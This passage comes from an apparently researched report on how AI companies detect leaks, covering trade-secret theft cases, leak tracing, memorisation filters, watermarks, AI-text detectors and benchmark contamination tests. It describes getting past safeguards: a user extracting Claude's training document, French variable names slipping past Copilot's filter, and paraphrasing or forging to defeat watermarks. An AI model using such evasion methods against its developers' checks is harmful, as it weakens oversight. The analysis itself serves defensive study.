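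Google's data loss prevention software monitored and logged certain transfers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024). TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* describes how Ding allegedly evaded it by copying material from Google's source files into a notes application on his work laptop and uploading it as PDFs. Fingerprinting might still have caught the copied text, but it is not public whether Google had registered that text or whether its software read PDFs. Uploads from Google's network to Google's own cloud service may also have looked ordinary.

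Google seems to have become suspicious only in December 2023, more than 18 months after the first upload, when Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no intention of leaving, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted his copies. He resigned on 26 December. The Justice Department says he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so apparently after he signed the statement. In January 2024 the FBI searched his home and found the files in an online account.

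In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge threw out the espionage convictions in August. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that taking them would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison for the thefts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

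Ding's lawyers argued that he had copied personal notes to help him remember his work, and The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that he forwarded the secrets to anyone. Investigators can tell from a transfer log that a file reached someone's private account, but they need other evidence to establish what that person meant to do with it.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, noticed a theft much sooner, if the account in xAI's *Complaint* (2025) is right. The company sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who had worked on its Grok model. It alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025, resigned three days later and left on 1 August. xAI describes the files in broad terms, as "cutting-edge AI technologies with features superior to those offered by ChatGPT". Li had accepted a job at OpenAI, starting on 19 August.

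xAI discovered the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from software meant to detect and prevent exfiltration. By then 17 days had passed, and Li had been gone for ten. According to xAI, he had renamed and compressed the files and deleted his browser history and system logs. The security software's records survived, presumably because they were stored where he couldn't delete them. But the software evidently didn't block the transfer, and nobody at xAI acted on the logs until after he had left. Had someone reviewed them in the four days between his resignation and his last day, xAI could have confronted him while he was still an employee.

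xAI says that Li admitted the copying in writing and in two meetings with his lawyer present. These are allegations in a lawsuit, though Beck Reed Riden, a law firm, notes that the court found xAI likely to succeed on its trade-secret claim when it issued a temporary restraining order against him. xAI had less success with a separate suit accusing OpenAI of encouraging its staff to steal. A judge dismissed that suit for the second time in June 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported, because asking new employees about their past work is not the same as encouraging theft. Here too, a company's own logs end at the point where the files leave.

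### Tracing a leak after publication

Transfer logs are less useful when an employee reads a memo and describes it to a journalist, because no file leaves the company. An investigator then has to trace the leak back from the published article.

The usual place to start is the access log of each document that contains the published information. Suppose an article draws on three internal documents, and that 100 of the company's 2,000 employees opened each one. If they had opened them independently of one another, the expected number of people who opened all three by chance would be

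`2,000 × 0.05³ = 0.25`

so a single name on all three lists would stand out. In practice, colleagues on the same project read the same documents, and a dozen of them may have opened all three for good reasons. The source may not even be on the lists, because people also learn things in meetings.

A company can prepare to trace leaks by giving every recipient a slightly different copy of a document. If a memo has 20 places where either of two wordings would do ("begin" or "start", for example), there are 2^20 possible versions, or about a million. If 1,000 recipients get randomly assigned versions, the chance that anyone else has the same version as the leaker is about 0.1%. An article that quotes a passage with only four of the 20 places still narrows the list to the leaker and about 62 others.

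The method fails if the journalist paraphrases, because the chosen words disappear. A difference in substance, such as a slightly different number in each copy, would survive paraphrasing, but staff would then be working from wrong numbers. Two recipients who compare their copies will also notice the differences.

Decoy documents are files that nobody needs for their work, with titles that would interest someone looking for secrets. Opening one alerts the company. Honest employees have little reason to open one, so alerts should be rare and worth investigating, although curious staff and automatic search tools will also trigger them. A decoy won't catch someone who leaks only the documents they normally work with.

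Investigators need to know which documents an article is based on before access lists or decoys can help them. In February 2026 Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reported, from a single unnamed source, that OpenAI's security staff use a custom version of ChatGPT to compare news articles with access logs. According to The Decoder's summary of her report, *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, staff paste in the article and the system searches internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. It then suggests files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them.

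A language model can connect a journalist's paraphrase with a memo that shares no sentences with it. For the same reason, its matches are weaker evidence than a fingerprint match. Dozens of messages may mention the same launch date, and a search for the closest match will return a result even if the journalist heard the news over the phone. An investigator who treats the top result as the source could accuse an innocent person.

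Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know how well the tool works, and there are no published figures for how often it identifies the right document or the wrong employee. According to The Decoder, it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone with it or exactly how it differs from the ordinary product. The Decoder speculates that it may be related to an internal data-analysis agent that OpenAI's engineers have presented publicly.

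### Confidentiality and the reporting of risks

Employers have good reasons to keep safety documents confidential. A leaked report helps attackers, and staff may write less frankly if they expect their words to reach the news. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have also lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets, according to The Information.

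One concern about tracing leaks is that a company can use the same methods to identify an employee who reports a danger it is hiding. The search of Slack and email that finds someone selling source code would also find that employee. People who fear being identified may keep quiet even when the law protects them, and it is hard to know how many do because they leave no record.

AI companies' past conduct has made the worry more credible. Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees had to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity. OpenAI has since dropped the policy, but whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate. The Information reports that when the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin organisation, asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one replied with a cease-and-desist letter. More recently, OpenAI and Anthropic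 have updated their policies for handling complaints.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, bars developers of the largest models from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. The act doesn't list journalists, so a tool that traces a leak from a news article is mostly searching for people whom SB 53 doesn't protect.

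Federal trade-secret law already protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. This partly answers the employers' objection, because reporting to an authority doesn't give the secret to a competitor. However, a model can be dangerous even if its developer hasn't broken any law. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act to cover reports of such dangers nationwide.

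SB 53 also requires the larger developers to offer an internal channel for anonymous reports. If the security team's software can search every message in the company, that anonymity depends on what the software is allowed to read. A developer could block the software from reading the reporting channel and have someone outside the security team approve each search for a source. It is unknown whether OpenAI has done either.

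## Why generated text escapes matching, and what can replace it

When an employee has a chatbot summarise a confidential memo, the summary is new, so no one has registered it, and it may share no long passage with the memo. Registering it afterwards won't help detect the next summary, because the model will word that one differently.

*WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a study of watermarks, uses BERTScore to measure how much generated text varies. BERTScore measures similarity in meaning, scaled so that unrelated texts score 0 and identical texts score 1. Paraphrases scored 0.63 against their originals, but two texts that a model wrote for the same prompt scored 0.13. Two summaries of one memo would probably score higher, because the memo limits what they can contain.

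### How quickly shared passages disappear

Matching depends on runs of unchanged words. Let *p* be the probability that a word survives rewording, and assume that each word survives or changes independently of the others. A passage of *n* words then survives intact with probability

`p^n`

| Share of words kept | 8-word passages intact | 13-word passages intact | 20-word passages intact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
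| 95% | 66% | 51% | 36% |
| 80% | 17% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

In the earlier example, winnowing needed about 100 letters, or roughly 20 words, to guarantee a match. If a rewrite keeps 80% of the words, the chance that an intact 20-word run survives is about 99% for a 2,000-word memo and about 35% for a 200-word paragraph. If the rewrite keeps half the words, the chance for the whole memo is less than one in a thousand.

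Looking for shorter runs would raise more false alarms, as small values of *k* did in winnowing. The assumption of independence is also only approximate, because a model that paraphrases a memo will usually keep the product names and benchmark scores but rewrite the sentences around them. Long runs then disappear, while the rarest words remain.

### Blocking copies while the model writes

A developer could instead try to stop its model from writing protected text. Language models memorise some of their training data and can repeat it. To prevent this, GitHub's programming assistant Copilot has an optional filter that blocks suggestions that overlap with public code for about 150 characters.

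Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a stricter filter to test how much such a defence can achieve. Before the model adds a token, their software checks whether it would complete a ten-token sequence on a list drawn from the training text. If so, the software sets that token's probability to zero and the model picks another. The list is stored as a Bloom filter, a compact table that sometimes reports a sequence it doesn't contain but never misses one it does. For 800 gigabytes of training text, a table of only the repeated sequences took up 1.6 gigabytes, while a table of all the sequences would have needed 40.5 gigabytes.

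The filter worked as designed, but the models still produced near-copies. When the filter blocked a token, the model often produced a close substitute, such as "&" for "and", a misspelling or different spacing, and then continued with the memorised text. One change every ten tokens is enough to pass the filter, but a human reader would hardly notice it.

Copilot's own filter had the same weakness. It stopped the assistant from completing a famous function from the video game Quake, but Copilot produced the function when the prompt used French variable names. Some near-copies with changed capitals or small errors also passed the filter in response to ordinary prompts. When Ippolito and colleagues tested models without any filter, they found up to twice as much memorised text by counting near-copies as well as exact ones.

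A filter that also blocks near-copies needs a definition of "near". Ippolito and colleagues scored texts by their overlapping word sequences and chose a threshold by reading examples. They warn that this method both overcounts and undercounts near-copies.

### Claude's "soul document"

A model can also memorise a confidential document that its developer used in training. In late 2025, a user, Richard Weiss, noticed that Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes included a section called "soul_overview" when it reproduced its supposed instructions. Models often invent such text, but Weiss, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), reported that he regenerated the response ten times and saw only one difference, a missing parenthesis.

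The repetition was a clue because ordinary answers diverge quickly. If a model has a 99.9% chance of choosing the same token at every step, a 1,000-token passage comes out unchanged about 37% of the time. At 80%, the figure used as an illustration earlier, it would almost never come out unchanged. Near-identical runs therefore suggest memorised text, although a model can also repeat the same mistake every time.

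Weiss recovered about 14,000 tokens of text describing the character and values that Anthropic wanted the model to have, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (2025). Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed within days that the text was based on a real document used in training. Particle.news' *Anthropic Confirms Claude 4.5 ‘Soul’ Text Came From Internal Training Guide* summarises her as saying that the extracted versions were largely faithful but not perfectly accurate.

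On 21 January 2026, Anthropic published the full document as Claude's "constitution" and gave up nearly all rights to it. Willison (2026) puts its length at more than 35,000 tokens, two and a half times what Weiss had recovered. Anthropic had said in December that it was still revising the text, so differences between the recovered and published versions would include both extraction errors and later edits.

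In this case, a customer asked a question and received an answer that reproduced the document's text nearly verbatim. No file left Anthropic's systems, so transfer logs like those that exposed the thefts at Google and xAI would have shown nothing unusual. A filter with the document's fingerprint could probably have blocked the answer, but a user could have evaded the filter by asking for the same content in French. The document also describes how Claude should behave, so the model may paraphrase parts of it in any conversation about its values.

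### Claude Code and its rewrites

Other people's models can also rewrite a leak after it gets out. According to *Inside Claude Code*, Anthropic accidentally released the source code for Claude Code on 30 March 2026, when version 2.1.88 went out on npm, a public registry of software packages, with a source map. This file translates scrambled program code back into its readable form. Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain startup, found the source map and published more than 512,000 lines of code in 1,900 files. Anthropic called this "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" in a statement quoted by IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* (2026).

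Anthropic withdrew the package, but users had already made more than 40,000 copies. It then sent copyright notices to GitHub, which disabled over 8,100 repositories within hours, according to Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak*, a timeline by a company that makes a competing tool. Some of the disabled repositories were only copies of a public Anthropic repository that contained none of the leaked code. Gizchina's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code Source* quotes Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, as saying that those notices were a mistake. A less established source, Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked 512,000 Lines of Claude Code Source*, reports that Anthropic narrowed its demand to 96 copies and adaptations. If that is right, only about 1% of the disabled repositories remained in dispute. Comparing file hashes would have separated unaltered copies of the leak from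 repositories that contained none of it.

Hashes wouldn't have found the rewrites. According to Kilo, the developer Sigrid Jin used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to convert the whole program from TypeScript to Python. The result, claw-code, collected 50,000 GitHub stars (similar to likes) in about two hours. Code translated into another language shares few long passages with the original, though some names and messages may survive.

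The evidence about these rewrites is thin. Stars measure popularity, and neither account includes a test of how much of the original's behaviour claw-code reproduces. Intelligibberish calls it a "clean-room" version, meaning one written by people who have seen only a description of the original, but Kilo describes a direct conversion.

### Can a classifier recognise machine writing?

Since a generated leak has no original to match, a company might look for signs that a machine wrote it. OpenAI offered a classifier for this but withdrew it in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) tested the classifier on text continuations by GPT-3.5. When set to flag 1% of human texts, it caught 30% of GPT-3.5's texts, and 16% after another model had reworded them.

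Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, argue that every detector of this kind faces a limit. It depends on the total variation distance between the probabilities *M(s)* and *H(s)* with which a machine and a human write each possible text *s*:

`TV = ½ · Σ_s |M(s) − H(s)|`

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if a machine and humans write every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never write the same text. Suppose each text is one word. The machine writes "begin" 80% of the time and "start" 20%, while humans write them 60% and 40% of the time. The probabilities differ by 0.2 for each word, and TV is half the sum of these differences, which is 0.2. The share of machine texts that a detection rule flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. For example, a rule that flags every "begin" catches 80% of machine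 texts and 60% of human ones.

The argument measures a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. If the false-positive rate is *f*, recall can be at most *f* + TV and can't exceed 1. Adding up this maximum over all values of *f* from 0 to 1 gives the bound:

`AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2`

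For a TV of 0.2, the upper limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68, though the best detector in the one-word example reaches only 0.60. If a company can accept only one false alarm per 100,000 harmless messages, its recall at the same TV can be at most about 20%.

Sadasivan and colleagues expect better models to write more like humans, which would reduce the total variation distance (TV) between human and generated text. They found this trend across four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, but had to simplify the texts drastically to estimate TV. The trend may not hold for later models, which companies train to answer in a particular style.

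Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but reply that it applies to one text at a time. Several texts from the same source provide more evidence. In the one-word example, 100 independent texts contain about 80 uses of "begin" if a machine wrote them and 60 if a human did. Flagging any collection with more than 70 catches about 99% of the machine's and between 1% and 2% of the humans'. In general, the number of texts needed for an AUROC of ε grows in proportion to

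`(1 / TV²) · log(1 / (1 − ε))`

so halving the distance quadruples the number. In one of their experiments, a simple detector's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it judged two texts together. Longer texts helped too, even after rewording, which lowered performance by about 15%.

This works for a social media account that posts every day, the paper's main example, because all its posts can be judged together. But a leaked paragraph may be the only sample available. Messages from many employees don't count as repeated samples either, because some employees wrote their own and others used a model.

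Even a perfect detector of machine writing wouldn't reliably identify leaks, because text written by a model isn't necessarily confidential. If staff send a million messages a day and use a model to write 300,000 of them, the detector would flag all 300,000. At most ten of those would concern a leak, and the detector would miss every leak typed by hand.

### Searching a log by meaning

The developer does have one advantage over an outside detector: it runs the model, so it can keep everything the model writes. Krishna and colleagues propose using this log to recognise outputs later. The software turns each output `y_i` into an embedding, a list of numbers `v(y_i)` that reflects its meaning. It converts a suspicious text *y* in the same way and finds the closest entry:

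`score(y) = max_i [v(y) · v(y_i)] / [|v(y)| · |v(y_i)|]`

The fraction is 1 for lists that point in the same direction. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. The software reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold, which the developer sets using human-written texts. The bound on AUROC doesn't apply, because the search doesn't depend on whether the text looks machine-generated.

To test this, Krishna and colleagues built a paraphrasing model called DIPPER, trained on different English translations of the same novels. Its heaviest setting changed roughly 60% of the words and reordered sentences. If each word independently has a 40% chance of surviving, fewer than one in a thousand 8-word passages would remain intact. Yet a search of 9,000 logged answers found 95% of GPT-2's reworded answers, while wrongly flagging 1% of human texts.

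The best search method was BM25, a standard search-engine formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. A method based on embeddings, which compares texts by meaning, found only 75%. Names and unusual terms evidently survive a paraphrase well enough to identify it.

In a larger test with 15 million logged outputs, the search found 97% of paraphrases for text generated in the style of books and 80% for text in the style of Wikipedia. With one million outputs, it had found more (98% and 90%), presumably because a smaller log contains fewer texts on the same subject. With 20-word queries, the search found less than a quarter of the paraphrases, and it needed about 50 words to work well.

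Storing a model's replies is cheap. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's replies in early 2023 came to about a trillion tokens, or five terabytes, a month. Searching a month's replies for one text would take 130 seconds on a laptop. That is fast enough for an investigator with one suspicious article, but a company that checked a million outgoing messages a day would need about 1,500 laptops, unless it used a faster index. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would again face 10,000 false alarms a day.

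The privacy risk is harder to reduce. The log contains customers' conversations, and anyone allowed to search it can learn whether a particular text is in it. Krishna and colleagues suggest admitting only trusted users, answering only yes or no, and limiting the number of searches. The log would also be worth stealing. If the developer deletes old entries to limit these risks, it can no longer recognise leaks of those entries that surface later.

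For leak detection, a developer could log only the sessions in which its internal assistant reads confidential documents. The log would be much smaller and would exclude customers' sessions. A match would also be useful even though most machine-written text is harmless, because it would point to a particular employee, time and source document.

A search of the log can still flag human writing as machine-written. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that this can happen when somebody asks a model to paraphrase an existing human text, because the log then contains a version of that text. In their tests, the search flagged the original every time. An investigator can catch some of these cases by comparing dates, since an article published before the log entry can't have come from it.

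### Watermarks in the choice of words

An output watermark makes a log unnecessary. The software changes how the model chooses words so that the text carries a pattern that someone with a secret key can test for. In terms of the bound, the watermark increases the distance between the model's writing and human writing.

The best-known design comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before generating each token, the software seeds a random number generator with the key and the preceding token or tokens. It uses the generator to mark a random share γ of the vocabulary as "green" and the rest as "red". It then adds a constant δ to the score of every green token and samples as usual.

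In the earlier example, "short", "long" and "odd" followed "The meeting was" with probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. If only "long" is green and δ is 2, its score rises from 1 to 3, and the probabilities become 25.9%, 70.5% and 3.5%. After a different word, "short" might be green instead, so the watermark doesn't favor the same word everywhere. A larger δ makes the watermark stronger but distorts the text more.

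The detector needs only the text and the key. It works out the green list at each position and counts how many of the *T* tokens, *G*, are green. Text without the watermark should have about γ*T*, and the z-score measures how far the count is above that:

`z = (G − γT) / √(T·γ·(1 − γ))`

If half the vocabulary is green and 130 of 200 tokens are green, z is 30 / 7.07, or 4.2. Under a normal distribution, unwatermarked text has about a 1 in 90,000 chance of scoring that high. Under the exact binomial distribution, which *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) uses, the chance is about 1 in 75,000. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) likewise found that the z-test raised more false alarms than its formula predicted. A company that needs very low error rates should therefore use the exact distribution.

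Rewording weakens this signal gradually. If the green list depends on one preceding token, a token keeps its signal when it and the token before it both survive, which has a probability of *p*². At *p* = 0.8, that is 64%, compared with a 17% chance that an 8-word passage survives intact. Pairs of words are far too short for a fingerprint, but the watermark can use them because a pair in unwatermarked text is green only half the time, and the detector measures the surplus of green pairs above that level.

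In the example, rewording at *p* = 0.8 would lower the green share from 65% to about 60% and z from 4.2 to 2.7. Reaching a z of 4 again would take about 430 tokens of equally reworded text, or more than 2,800 at *p* = 0.5.

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, chooses tokens differently, using a tournament. In its simplest form, the software draws two candidate tokens from the model's ordinary probabilities. The key and the preceding tokens determine a value of 0 or 1 for each candidate, and the one with the higher value wins, with ties broken at random. The full method runs several rounds. Averaged over all keys, each token keeps its original probability, so the watermark needn't favour particular words overall.

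Without the watermark, tokens have an average value of 0.5. If the two candidates differ, the winner's average rises to 0.75, because its value is 0 only when both candidates have a value of 0. If both are the same token, the average stays at 0.5. For "The meeting was", the candidates differ 49% of the time and the overall average is 0.62. At a temperature of 0.5, they differ only 23% of the time and the overall average falls to 0.56.

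All watermarks of this type are hard to apply to predictable text, such as a quotation, a standard legal clause or a list of figures, because it offers few alternative words. *CORE-BREW* (2026) explains that forcing the pattern onto such text can damage its fluency or accuracy, while skipping those passages means the detector needs a longer text.

SynthID-Text's Bayesian detector estimates how likely a text's observed values are with and without the watermark, then returns the probability that the text is watermarked, as *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (2026) describes. That probability also depends on the share of texts assumed to be watermarked. If that share is one in 100,000, the observed values must be about 100,000 times as likely with the watermark as without it for the probability to reach 50%.

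### Testing while the text arrives

A company that scans outgoing text wants to stop a transfer as soon as the evidence is strong enough. But if it recalculates the z-score after every token, the score has many opportunities to cross the threshold by chance, and the real false-positive rate rises above the intended one.

*Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) offers a solution that resembles betting. The detector starts with one unit of money and bets on each token being green. With half the vocabulary green, it could multiply its money by 1.3 after a green token and by 0.7 after a red one. In unwatermarked text, the average factor is exactly 1, so it can't expect to profit. By a result called Ville's inequality, the chance that its money *ever* reaches 1/α is then at most α:

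`P(M_t ≥ 1/α at some time t) ≤ α`

*Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (2026) points out that the company can therefore check after every token and stop whenever the money reaches 1/α, without raising the false-alarm rate above α. With α at one in 100,000, a million unwatermarked messages a day would cause at most about ten false alarms a day on average. If 65% of tokens are green, the money grows by nearly 5% per token and reaches 100,000 after about 250 tokens. A single test at a fixed length would need around 200 tokens for an even chance of detecting the watermark. The best bets depend on the watermark's strength, which rewording changes, so the 2026 method adjusts its bets after each token.

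### How well the replacements survive rewording

Watermarks appeared fairly robust to paraphrasing in early tests, but less so in recent tests with modern paraphrasing models. *OpenMarkX* (2025) compared two watermarks after Qwen3.5-9B, an openly available model, rewrote the text. *WoE Wrote It?* tested a watermark for models that route each token through selected parts of the network. The table gives the share of watermarked texts detected after rewording. Where the source reports how many unwatermarked texts were wrongly flagged, the figure is about 1%.

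| Method | Source | Rewording | Detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green-list watermark | Krishna and colleagues | One heavy rewrite | 57% |
| Green-list watermark | Sadasivan and colleagues | Repeated rewriting | 10% |
| Two watermarks | *OpenMarkX* | One rewrite | 25% and 32% |
| Two watermarks | *OpenMarkX* | Three rewrites | 12% and 17% |
| Routing watermark, two models | *WoE Wrote It?* | One rewrite | 35% and 57% |
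| Search of 15 million outputs | Krishna and colleagues | One rewrite | 80% and 97% |
| Search of 1,000 outputs | Sadasivan and colleagues | Five rewrites | Below 60% |

The tests used different models and text lengths, so small differences mean little, but searching a log clearly works better after a single rewrite. Repeated rewriting makes both methods less effective, although some of the lost matches may be texts whose content has changed. Human raters judged that about 61% of DIPPER's fifth-round paraphrases preserved the content well. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, also notes that it is unclear whether the search fails in these cases or the text has lost its original meaning.

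*CORE-BREW* describes robustness to arbitrary rewording as an open problem for watermarks that work token by token. People can also forge a watermark. After a million requests to a watermarked model, Sadasivan and colleagues could estimate enough of the green lists for a person to write text that the detector attributed to the model. A positive test is therefore good evidence that the result did not arise by chance, but weaker evidence that nobody forged the watermark to frame the developer.

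Outsiders may be able to detect that a model is watermarked. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) describes a test in which a model chooses a word after slightly different sentences, and testers look for preferences that shift with the preceding words. The model's ordinary word preferences can produce the same pattern, so the result isn't always clear.

A thief who steals the weights can also generate text without the watermark, because the software adds it during sampling and the thief can skip that step. On its own servers, a developer could give the internal assistant a separate watermark key, so that a detector could distinguish the assistant's text from replies to customers. Neither that key nor a log would identify an employee who reads a confidential summary and retells it in a phone call.

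## Detecting leaked evaluation data

Leaked test questions do their damage when a model learns them. Investigators have to infer this from the model's behaviour, whereas a developer can search for copies of a leaked memo. Tests can be compromised even without a leak, because most benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, are public. A benchmark is no longer a valid test of a model that has trained on it or can look up the answers during the test.

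### How test questions reach a model

Developers train their models on text collected from the web, which often includes benchmark files that researchers have posted for others to use. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers most contamination accidental. Some people have accused developers of deliberately training on tests. Meta denied such an accusation about its Llama 4 models.

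Questions also spread a few at a time. Somebody quotes a hard one on a forum and others post the answer, or a paper prints some examples in an appendix. These copies usually lack the benchmark's name and any request not to train on its questions.

Testing a hosted model on unpublished questions discloses them to its provider. The training data for Claude Opus 4.6 included conversations from users who had opted in, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A researcher who pastes an unpublished question into an opted-in account may therefore be contributing it to the next model's training data. A contract can prohibit training on the questions, but the provider still receives them.

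Finally, a model that can browse the web or run programs may find the answers during the test. Checks on its training data won't reveal this.

### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique marker placed in a document so that finding it elsewhere shows that someone copied the document. The best-known one in AI is in BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that Google and many outside researchers published in 2022. Its files contain a sentence asking that benchmark data never appear in training data, followed by an identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits.

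Before training, a developer can search its data for the identifier in the canary string and discard every document that contains it. After training, a tester can give the model the beginning of the string and see whether it completes the identifier. The identifier's 32 hexadecimal digits allow 16^32 combinations, or about 3 × 10^38, so a model is extremely unlikely to get them all right by guessing.

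The marker works only if developers filter for it and the filter catches every copy. OpenAI disclosed in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had got into GPT-4's training data by accident, and it left the benchmark out of its published results.

A model that recites the identifier must have trained on text containing it, but that text might not be the test. It could be an article about canary strings, or an unrelated essay whose author added the string to keep the essay out of training data. To find out, a tester would have to check whether the model can also complete the test's questions. A model that can't recite the identifier may still have trained on the test, either too few times to memorise the digits or from a copy with the identifier removed.

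The marker is also easy to lose because it sits next to the questions. Suppose a developer's training data contains a marked file of 1,000 test questions and 200 forum posts that each quote a different question without the marker. A filter that searches for the marker removes the file but keeps the posts, so the model still trains on a fifth of the test.

### Searching the training data

A developer can also search its training data for the test questions. Software typically looks for a run of consecutive words, often 13, that appears in both a question and a training document, and it can hash the passages to speed up the search. The developer then deletes the matching documents or reports a separate score for the questions without a match.

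Outsiders can't repeat this search, because developers rarely release their training data. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, also point out that filters can have bugs and that developers may check only selected benchmarks. The search can also raise false alarms when a test and the training data draw on the same source, as with SQuAD, a reading test built on passages from Wikipedia.

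Searches for shared word sequences can miss reworded test questions, since a paraphrase leaves few long sequences intact. In 2023, Shuo Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B, a fairly small Meta model, on paraphrased or translated test questions. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose to about the level of GPT-4, but searches for shared word sequences found nothing.

Yang's group proposed searching by meaning instead. For each test question, embeddings retrieve the most similar training texts, and a language model then judges whether any of them rephrases the question. In public training collections, the group found versions of 8% to 18% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. The models in this experiment are now old, but the weakness it exposed is in the earlier search method and doesn't depend on the model.

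### Does the model know the order of the questions?

Oren and colleagues devised a test that needs no access to the training data. Benchmark questions usually have no natural order, so a model should predict them better in their published order than in other orders only if it was trained on the published file. A model that has memorised the file predicts each question more easily after the question that precedes it there.

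The tester joins the questions into one long text and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to each token. This total is the text's log probability. The tester then shuffles the questions *m* times, computes the log probability of each shuffled version, and counts how many exceed that of the published order:

`p = (number of shuffles that score higher + 1) / (m + 1)`

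With 99 shuffles, *p* is 0.01 if the published order scores higher than all of them and 0.31 if 30 shuffles score higher than it. If a model hasn't seen the file, the published order is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 orders. At a threshold of 0.01, the chance of wrongly concluding that such a model has seen the file is therefore at most 1%.

This version is slow, because reaching a *p*-value of one in a billion takes a billion shuffles. The faster version cuts the file into *r* blocks, shuffles the questions within each block, and computes the advantage of the published order:

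`s_i = log p(block i in published order) − average log p(block i shuffled)`

A standard t-test then checks whether the average advantage is greater than zero:

`t = mean(s) / (sd(s) / √r)`

If the average advantage over 50 blocks is 2, with a standard deviation of 5, then *t* is about 2.8, and an unexposed model would score that high only about 0.3% of the time. The published order only has to do better than the average shuffle fairly consistently, even if some shuffles beat it.

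To test this, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on 20 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, and planted ten small test sets in the data. All seven sets that appeared at least ten times gave *p*-values below one in ten billion. The three that appeared once went undetected, with *p*-values from 0.16 to 0.48. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

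They then tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of widespread copying. The most suspicious result was a *p*-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions. They advise caution about this result because they ran 31 such tests, and at least one *p*-value that low would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

The guarantee also requires that the questions have no inherent order. If a file numbers its questions or puts duplicates next to each other, a model may assign a higher probability to the published order without having been trained on it. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of the 57 subject tests in MMLU had this problem. As a check, they ran their contamination test on BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical papers, whose training data couldn't have included the benchmarks. They ask benchmark creators to shuffle their questions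 before publication and to say that they have done so.

Even with a properly shuffled file, the test detects only copies that keep the order. Questions quoted separately on a forum don't preserve that order, and a developer that removes duplicates from its training data may leave fewer than four copies. The tester also needs the probabilities the model assigns to a text the tester chooses, which many hosted services don't provide.

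### Was this text in the training data?

Other methods, known as membership inference, try to establish whether a single text was in the training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a popular one called Min-K% Prob. It starts from the observation that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words to which the model gives a very low probability, whereas a text from the training data contains fewer of them. The software takes the *k*% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, *E* tokens in all, and averages their logarithms:

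`Min-K%(x) = (1/E) · Σ log p(x_i | x_1 … x_(i−1))`

If a question has ten tokens and *k* is set to 20, only the two least likely tokens count. If their probabilities are 0.001 and 0.01, the score is −5.8. If they are 0.05 and 0.1, it is −2.6. With a threshold of −4, the software would class the question as training data only in the second case.

A low probability can also reflect the context. Almost any name could follow "My sister is called", so even a familiar name will have a low probability there. Min-K%++, a refinement that *Gap-K%* (2026) uses as a starting point, therefore compares each token with the alternatives:

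`z_t = (log p(x_t) − μ) / σ`

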